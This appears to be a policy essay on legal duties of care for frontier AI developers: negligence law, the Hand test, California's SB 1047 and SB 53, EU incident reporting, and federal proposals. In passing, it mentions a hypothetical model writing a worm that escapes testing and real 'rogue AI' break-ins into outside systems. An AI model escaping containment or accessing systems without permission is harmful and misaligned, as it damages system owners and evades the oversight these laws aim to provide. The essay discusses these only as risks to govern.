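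Foreseeability has become easier to prove because developers name biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers in their own frameworks. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that, during a test, writes a computer worm that escapes and damages millions of machines. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, a developer could hardly call such an escape unforeseeable. But judges apply foreseeability flexibly, and sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay.

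The best-known case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court found the tugs at fault. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires.

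Industry custom counts more against a developer that falls short of it than in favour of one that follows it. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A large American developer that didn't automatically block dangerous biology requests would now have trouble defending itself, because its main competitors block them. If all of them neglected a cheap and effective safeguard, a court could still find them all negligent.

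Many AI safeguards, though, are expensive or unproven, whereas a radio was cheap and plainly worked. A court would have less reason to blame a whole industry for omitting a measure with only a modest effect, such as Moonshot's removal of hacking material from its training data.

### The Hand test

Hand put the question of cost into a formula in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. An owner is careless to omit a precaution if

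B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a developer is considering a filter that would cost $20 million a year, including the losses to legitimate users whose requests it would wrongly block. The filter is meant to prevent a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, the minimum in SB 1047. It is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than four percentage points. Lowering the chance from 6% to 1% would prevent an average of $25 million in damage a year (0.05 × $500 million), so the developer would be careless to omit the filter. Lowering it from 3% to 1% would prevent only $10 million, so the developer could reasonably leave the filter out.

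Current tests can't show whether the starting figure is 3% or 6%. To turn GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's Zero Energy range into a yearly probability, a court would need to know how many criminals would attempt an attack, how many would get past the developer's other safeguards, and how many real companies would stop them. Expert witnesses could defend very different answers.

The problem gets worse as the harm gets larger. If the loss were $100 billion, the same $20 million filter would be worth having if it lowered its yearly chance by just 0.02 percentage points. Specialists can't estimate risks that precisely. The results of Active Site's laboratory trial alone moved their median estimate of the chance of a very large outbreak by 0.1 percentage points, five times the reduction that would justify the filter.

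The formula can still settle easy cases. A $1 million filter would need to lower the chance of the $500 million attack by only 0.2 percentage points to justify its cost, so experts who put the reduction anywhere between two and five points would all agree that the developer should have used it. Preventing a $500 million harm could not by itself justify a delay that cost $10 billion, even if the harm were certain. The standard is vague mainly for expensive safeguards against unlikely disasters, and most of the argument is about those safeguards.

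Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them a formula. A developer would still help its case by writing down its estimates and reasons before a release, because jurors could then see what it had weighed.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Earlier versions of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed this to "reasonable care" throughout the bill in August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that supported the bill, explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. An assurance is a statement about the result, so even a very careful developer may be unable to give one.

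The change helped developers only to a limited extent, because the bill still banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener also amended the bill so that developers would face civil penalties for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The same amendments listed what a court should consider when judging a developer's care, and the final list had four factors. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft had already mentioned the precautions and tests of companies with comparable models, as well as practices that experts at universities and non-profits recognised.

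| Factor in SB 1047 | Evidence a developer could offer | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of its safety and security protocol | Threat models, planned tests and conditions for shutting a model down | How good the protocol had to be |
| How faithfully it followed the protocol | Dated test records and approvals | Little, if the protocol was specific |
| How the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models | Competitors' published protocols | Whether the whole industry was doing too little |
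| The quality and rigour of its work on the risks | Full test results, outside reviews and attempts to defeat the safeguards | How much testing was enough |

The California Legislature made none of these factors conclusive, so the rule from *The T.J. Hooper* still applied. A developer could have learned from the list which records to keep, but not what test result or level of protection would be enough.

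### Can a developer know in advance?

Critics objected that "reasonable care" was not definite enough to follow or enforce. One critic quoted by SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, asked, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" The outlet also reported a complaint that the bill was "premature" because AI models had no standardised security frameworks. Martin Casado, of the investment firm a16z, called the amendments "window dressing".

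Hindsight strengthens the objection. A developer might test a model for three months, add several filters and release it in good faith. After an attack, jurors would know which trick the attacker used, and the precaution that would have stopped it could look obvious.

The bill's supporters replied that developers already face this uncertainty. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* argues that ordinary negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care or risk paying for the foreseeable harm that results, and that the bill "provides more clarity than existing tort law". Zvi Mowshowitz added in *Guide to SB 1047* that under this standard nobody has to "prove" anything or prevent every harm.

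Surgeons and drivers also work under a duty that nobody has fully written down, which is a good answer to the claim that the bill invented an impossible standard. But surgeons can consult many earlier cases and the settled practices of their profession. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little, if any, case law on developers of general-purpose frontier models. People have since sued developers, but the early cases Ramakrishnan describes mostly involve chatbots and vulnerable users. A ruling on whether a company should have noticed a suicidal teenager's distress would give the company little guidance on how many outside testers should try to get past its biology filter.

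The supporters were also partly right that a written plan would have made the duty clearer. If a company had skipped a test it promised in its protocol, a court could have found a violation without deciding what was reasonable.

The content of the protocol was harder to judge. It had to describe protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, so a developer could not use this requirement to work out what reasonable care meant. A senior officer also had to sign a yearly statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. The protocol would therefore have made it much easier to tell whether a company had kept its promises than whether those promises were adequate.

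SB 1047 also went further than existing negligence law, which its supporters said it clarified. A negligence suit normally begins after harm occurs, but the bill would have let California's attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous release beforehand. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law also covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. In the hypothetical port attack, which disabled the cargo systems but injured nobody, shippers who lost money on late goods might recover nothing in a negligence suit, though their losses could still have counted toward SB 1047's $500 million threshold.

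### When someone else commits the crime

A developer sued over the port attack would probably point out that a criminal gang carried it out. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly accept this defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers that publish thresholds for criminal misuse would find it hard to argue that they couldn't have foreseen it.

Some courts may still refuse to hear such claims. Courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. Ramakrishnan also cites rulings that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences. Courts in different states could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI model.

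Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner later uses the skill to steal cryptocurrency. He thinks the developer should not have to pay just because it released a good tutor, but he rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. A court could reasonably treat the port attack differently, because the developer's own tests had shown the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in port software.

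The victim also has to prove causation, which usually means showing that the harm would not have happened anyway. In the port example, the gang had a 0.5% chance of success without the model and 10% with it. If an attack with the model succeeds, there is about a 95% chance that it would have failed without the model (9.5 ÷ 10). Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so this evidence would be enough to prove causation. If the model had raised the gang's chance only from 0.5% to 0.9%, the figure would be 44%, which would not be enough.

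This reasoning, which some American courts have used in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, requires that a model at least double the chance of success. Uplift trials the size of Active Site's can't settle for a court whether a model does this, because they would probably miss a doubling.

Records of what the gang asked and what the model answered would be much better evidence. A developer may have them if it hosts the model, but usually won't if the model is open-weight. van der Merwe and colleagues add that a victim of online theft may never learn that the thief used AI. SB 1047's duty to make models' actions traceable would have helped a little.

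Even with complete records, a victim who sues for negligence has to show that the missing precaution caused the harm. If criminals would have got past a better filter anyway, the developer's failure to install it did not cause the harm. SB 1047 covered harm that a model "materially enabled", and Calvin described this wording as preserving the ordinary rule. If criminals could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer whose model they used would not have been responsible.

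### Whether a lawsuit after a catastrophe deters

The threat of paying damages can persuade a company to take precautions, but that threat stops growing once the damages exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a pandemic that causes $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth five times its price to society, but only half its price to the company's owners.

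The same company could easily pay for the damage from a $500 million cyberattack, so among severe harms, lawsuits deter the smaller ones better than the larger ones. Doubts about causation weaken deterrence across the whole range. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the company would expect to pay for only half the damage it caused.

Lawsuits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle, which leaves no ruling to guide other companies. But the prospect of long litigation can influence a company's behavior. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which reputational risk deterred misconduct more than the money a company stood to lose in court.

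More troublingly, he also points out that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers. A test that finds a dangerous ability may become evidence against the company that ran it. A developer that never ran the test could say it didn't know about the danger, although a court might consider that ignorance careless. SB 1047 partly addressed this by counting rigorous investigation in a developer's favour.

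Strict liability would avoid disputes over what care was reasonable, because a developer would pay for the harm its model caused however careful it had been. Weil (2024) supported this approach in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, first published by Lawfare, arguing that building frontier AI should still be profitable if it creates more value than harm.

Ramakrishnan replies that developers receive only part of the value their models create. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withdraw useful functions, such as medical advice, whose benefits go mostly to other people. Strict liability would also leave victims to prove causation and would not help a bankrupt company pay. Several senators from both parties nonetheless called in autumn 2026 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them, according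 to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Ways to make the duty more definite

#### Government standards

On 16 September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for mandatory independent audits. The signatories argued that companies had released products that endangered users and that outsiders couldn't tell whether developers were keeping their own safety commitments.

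With a published standard, a developer would know what to do before a release, and a regulator could enforce the standard before anyone was hurt. It would also help victims prove negligence, because courts often treat violating a safety law as strong evidence of it. But a standard that named particular tests could become outdated as quickly as the multiple-choice biology tests did. A developer that complied could also still be found negligent, since courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care unless a legislature decides otherwise.

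#### A safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. SecureBio proposes one for developers that submit their models to independent biological tests and address the risks they reveal. SecureBio would also require such tests for any model that the federal government buys or uses. Virginia has ordered a study of a milder, voluntary system in which companies that passed an expert body's checks would earn a seal of approval.

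A safe harbour would protect a developer that looked for dangers and acted on what it found, which addresses the worry that testing creates evidence against the tester. SecureBio runs such tests, so it has an interest in demand for them, though it sells no model.

If a developer could earn protection from liability by passing an easy test, victims would lose their right to compensation and gain little safety. "Addressing" a risk could also be as hard to define as taking reasonable care. A legislature could limit these problems by protecting a developer only against claims about the dangers it had tested for, and by withdrawing the protection if the developer had hidden results or ignored a serious finding.

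#### Proof on demand

The Senate's stalled duty-of-care proposal would have let the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the secretary could also have sent government auditors to test the developer's products. If the government blocked a model, the developer could have challenged the decision in federal court. Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and Stan noted that the negotiators had published no text.

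Compared with a lawsuit after a catastrophe, this would let officials act while the harm was still preventable, and it would require the developer, which knows most about its model, to produce the evidence. If the secretary published reasons for each decision, other companies could gradually learn what was enough.

Without published criteria, however, the standard would depend on who was commerce secretary. The government's handling of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 shows what could happen. According to SecureBio, before Anthropic withdrew the model, officials raised their concerns through informal talks, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it.

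Review by a federal court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but judges would not know the probability of harm, the same problem they would have in applying the Hand test. They would have to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer had to prove its model safe enough, the government could block many models that were probably harmless. If the government had to prove a model dangerous, it could rarely act before an attack. A slow case would also hurt a developer that was right, because open-weight models might catch up with its model before the court ruled in its favor.

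## Whether testing and public institutions are ready for a binding duty

Even if legislators agreed on what "reasonable" means, they would have to decide whether testers and government agencies are ready to apply it. In late 2026 some American advocates and politicians wanted binding safety standards immediately, others wanted developers to disclose more first, and the White House relied on voluntary promises.

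### Standards, disclosure or promises

The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the Institute for Family Studies. In the letter, published by ARI, the signatories described the risks of the most advanced AI as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". They considered voluntary transparency inadequate because it would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted more examination of models, both before companies use them internally and before release, and asked Congress to let states add stricter rules.

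ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers publish safety frameworks that meet federal standards and that government examiners do most of the checking. Private verifiers accredited by the government could help. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk, so a developer couldn't choose all of its own verifiers.

Ziosi and colleagues, writing for Carnegie in November, favour starting with disclosure. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by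 Governor Newsom, first outlined this "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI. John Bailey, writing for AEI, similarly called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Ziosi and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough by itself. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents. One member of their writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI. The group discloses both moves, which are a reason to look for support for the argument from people without such ties, though they don't refute it.

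The White House accord of 29 September makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

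On the same day, Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, but Senator Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Cruz said this gave the board and the department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China.

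Cruz was still negotiating a duty of care with two other senators, so he was not defending purely voluntary promises. The positions also don't follow party lines. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called on national security grounds for mandatory testing before release. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

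### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its most visible effect is that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents to comply with it, alongside their older safety policies. ARI objected that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks and still comply. ARI also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

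The first prominent accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without following its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) quoted the group's founder calling this "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Part of the dispute was whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI cited expert judgements, including those of its Safety Advisory Group, but had said it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, understood OpenAI to be arguing that its own criteria were ambiguous, and he rejected that defence.

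This case weakens the idea that a state can enforce a company's promises without judging the science. If a company promises extra safeguards for any model with a certain ability, and nobody can measure that ability well, an attorney general may not be able to prove that the company broke its promise. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. A regulator could generalize this by interpreting any ambiguity in a framework against the company that wrote it.

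The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a larger gap, because California officials said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, said that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. In late August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI's support doesn't settle whether the rules are good, because a large company may support rules that it can afford more easily than its smaller rivals can.

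Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation anyway in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 15 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

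The suit shows that a state can act after an incident that its AI safety law didn't require anyone to report. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 works, because an attorney general can also pursue a misleading company under older consumer-protection laws. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law, but it joined a group of 15 states demanding answers about the same incident, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

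Enforcement was also slower than product development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the break-in and the lawsuit, and GPT-6.2 Astra two days after the lawsuit. The delay may be unavoidable, since a state has to gather evidence before it sues, but it means a lawsuit can't replace a review before release.

The number of incidents developers have reported privately is not yet public. SB 53 requires the state's emergency services office to publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027. A low number in the first summary could mean either that little went wrong or that most of what went wrong fell below the threshold, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

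### Europe's first months of enforcement

The early evidence from Europe mostly concerns incident reports, and it suggests a problem similar to California's.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents involving OpenAI: one in May 2026 that concerned RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the Act requires. Developers must report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model breaks into a system but does little damage, the incident may not qualify.

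Under both laws, regulators may therefore not learn of near misses, which could warn them before anyone is hurt. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for that reason. LawAI recommends reading the Act's definition in light of its purpose and giving companies more incentive to report voluntarily. Legislators could also change the trigger, for example by requiring a report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, regardless of the damage. Officials would then receive more reports of trivial events and need staff to sort them.

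Both incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026, so they show how the duty worked without penalties. Only later incidents will show whether the threat of a fine changes what companies report.

### Is the science too immature?

Bailey wrote in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) that the United States has "no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk". Opponents of a binding duty can reasonably ask how a regulator would enforce a standard that nobody can measure. A set of test questions can't show whether a novice could make a weapon, and even a laboratory trial with 153 people could have missed a doubling of the success rate.

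Weak tests are also a problem for the alternatives to a binding duty. A board that relies on its company's voluntary promises and an auditor hired under the White House accord both have to interpret the same test results, so removing the legal duty changes who makes the judgement but leaves it just as uncertain.

Immature science is a good reason not to write a pass mark into a statute, but a much weaker reason not to require testing at all. A legislature could already require developers to give outside testers access to a version of the model without safeguards, publish refusal rates and the number of runs, and finish promised tests before release. A regulator can check all of these without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Judging whether a model is safe enough to release is harder, and the objection that the science is immature still mostly applies there.

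Supporters of binding standards want an agency to be able to update them, since a test may become useless within a year. ARI argues that a federal law that doesn't give an agency this power could lock in an outdated standard, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when its members agree. But an agency that can rewrite the standard has a lot of discretion, and Cruz objected to giving the Commerce Department that much authority. Legislators can reduce the conflict by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, setting a review date and allowing appeals to a court, though each of these also slows the agency down.

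The disclosure-first approach works well when companies already have the information and keep it private, but less well when nobody has done the research. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a modest effect could cost millions of dollars, and a law that requires a company to publish its results gives it no reason to pay for one. Legislators who want to wait for better evidence should also say who will produce it.

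### Small models and computing thresholds

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, one of his main reasons, according to his veto message, was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used it in a risky setting. The industry group CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) summarises his concerns by saying that the bill was too broadly written and "not appropriately risk based". Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

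The problem grows as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, below California's threshold, and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, only just above the EU's.

A computing threshold is still useful for finding the first model to reach a new ability, because that model usually comes from a company spending heavily on training. Regulators can learn from tests of that model what to expect from the cheaper ones that will follow. The threshold works worst for specialised models, such as those trained on biological data, which might never come near 10^26 operations and might not have a more expensive predecessor.

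Critics cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted a threshold that regulators could update with other measures. SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can already designate a model trained with less computing power as a systemic risk. A law could also combine a computing threshold with a short screening test for smaller models in biology. Newsom's objection supports changes like these more than it supports having no duty, since a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

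### Does safety depend on the model or its use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the harm depends on information the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email, for example, could be sent to customers or to victims of a fraud. They concluded that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, such as in email services' filters, and that testers should look at how much a model adds to existing risks.

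This is a strong argument against expecting a developer to guarantee that nobody will misuse its model. It applies to cyberattacks, where the same request can come from a system's owner or a thief. It is weaker for detailed help with a pandemic weapon, which almost no member of the public needs for a legitimate purpose. Developers can also monitor accounts and vet users, which gives them information that isn't available to the model. A duty on the developer can therefore cover both the model and how the developer provides access to it.

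Regulating uses also has drawbacks. Another paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that rules on use can be as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so, because they may burden every business that uses AI rather than only a few developers. They also do little about the people who worry legislators most. A criminal gang attacking a port is already breaking the law and is unlikely to report its use of AI.

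In *Regulating AI Development*, published by the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) considers regulation of AI's applications within a country broadly feasible and already underway, but finds that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of frontier development, which is global. His doubt is about what one government can achieve, while Narayanan and Kapoor's would remain even if every government cooperated.

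### Whether agencies have the staff

Bailey complained in July that America had no agreed process for acting on AI risk, and no institution built to measure that risk or act on it. CAISI could test unreleased models only if their developers agreed, and it had no power over releases.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of testers is not the main obstacle. If seven developers each released five covered models a year, and each model occupied a team of five for six weeks, testing would take 1,050 person-weeks a year, or about 23 full-time testers. The agency would also need staff to build cyber ranges, read incident reports and defend its decisions in court, but the total would still be small for a national regulator.

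Finding the right people is harder. The agency would need specialists in virology, computer security and machine learning, and would compete for many of them with the companies it regulates. Launches also tend to come close together. With a 45-day review, the agency would be examining four or five models at a time on average, but could have ten in a busy autumn. A law has to specify what happens if the agency runs out of time. If the release goes ahead, an understaffed agency provides little protection, and if it has to wait, understaffing slows the whole industry.

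The government may intervene even if no agency is prepared to do so. When it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no statute that set a test, a deadline or a right of appeal. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by blocking everyone, so the order stopped the release. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* said officials seemed to "make up rules on the fly", and Bailey called the episode "vibe policymaking".

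This is good evidence that a voluntary system would not keep the government out of release decisions, but it doesn't show that a statutory agency would decide well. Much depends on who does the tests, which Senate negotiators were still arguing about in September. Senator Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, according to Stan. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles that the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat proposed in October, which included a federal role in testing. ARI would let private firms take over gradually as they prove themselves, but the government could always step in.

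### The effect on open-weight models

A duty not to release a dangerous model would most affect developers that publish their weights, because they can't rely on filters or recall a model after release. Some might stop publishing, and outside researchers and small companies would then lose access to models that few of them could build themselves.

A duty could depend on how dangerous a model is and leave most open-weight releases unaffected. SB 53 already gives smaller companies light duties, and even SB 1047 required a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. But exempting all open-weight models would leave out the releases that are hardest to correct.

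Whether an American law would keep such models from attackers is a harder question, because Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models, only months behind the leaders. If the law stopped an American company from publishing a model in January and a Chinese company published an equally capable one in April, the restriction would gain three months. That could be long enough to fix software, but American researchers would be worse off for as long as the restriction remained. A sensible law would therefore lift a restriction once it no longer protected anyone.

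### Conflicts between state and federal law

Cruz and the Trump administration object that companies can't follow a different AI law in every state. So far, state laws on frontier models conflict little. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions and requirements, apart from Illinois' audits. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline. OpenAI has endorsed using the shared approach as a basis for a national standard, and calls this "reverse federalism". The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

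The objection would become stronger if states required incompatible tests or disagreed about whether a company could release the same model. CSIS warns that differences over definitions and scope that can look minor have often blocked legislation. The federal government may also challenge or override some state laws under Executive Order 14365, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026). Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in November 2025 not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

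The sides could compromise by having Congress override state laws only where it replaces them with something at least as strong. ARI accepts this for narrow functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or accrediting evaluators, if the federal law meets ARI's minimum conditions. If Congress overrode the state laws before writing the federal standard, the country would have only the companies' promises in the meantime.

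### Who should bear the risk of error

Better evidence could settle part of each dispute, but people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the rest.

| Dispute | Evidence that would help | What would remain a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Immature tests | Larger uplift trials, and comparisons of test results with real attacks | How much doubt should delay a release |
| Computing thresholds | How often models below the threshold match those above it | How many harmless small models to test in order to find a dangerous one |
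| Model or use | How many attacks downstream defences stop | Whether developers or potential victims should pay for protection |
| Agency staff | How long reviews take and what they miss | Whether a model may go on sale if the agency is late |
| Open-weight models | How soon attackers could get an equal model elsewhere | How much researchers and small firms should give up for a few months' protection |
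| State laws | What it costs to comply with several laws at once | Whether a state may protect its residents more strictly than Congress does |

Suppose a two-month delay would cost a developer and its customers $1 billion but give the developer time to remove a flaw that could cause a $50 billion disaster. The delay would prevent an average loss of $500 million if the chance of disaster is 1%, and $1.5 billion if it is 3%, so it is worth its cost only in the second case. Current tests can't distinguish 1% from 3%, so someone has to decide whether it would be worse to delay wrongly or to release wrongly.

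Under a voluntary system, the developer decides whether to release a model. It bears much of the loss from an unnecessary delay, but most of the victims of a mistaken release are other people. A binding duty moves some of the risk of error onto developers and their customers, including hospitals or ports that could have used the model to find their own weaknesses sooner. Disclosure leaves the decision with the developer but makes a bad decision easier to discover, usually after the release.

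Many people who support the disclosure approach for ordinary cyberattacks might reject it for pandemics, because a society can learn from a $500 million attack and change its rules, but may not get that chance after a disease has spread around the world. A legislature could require government review of the most dangerous biological abilities and rely on disclosure and audits for everything else.
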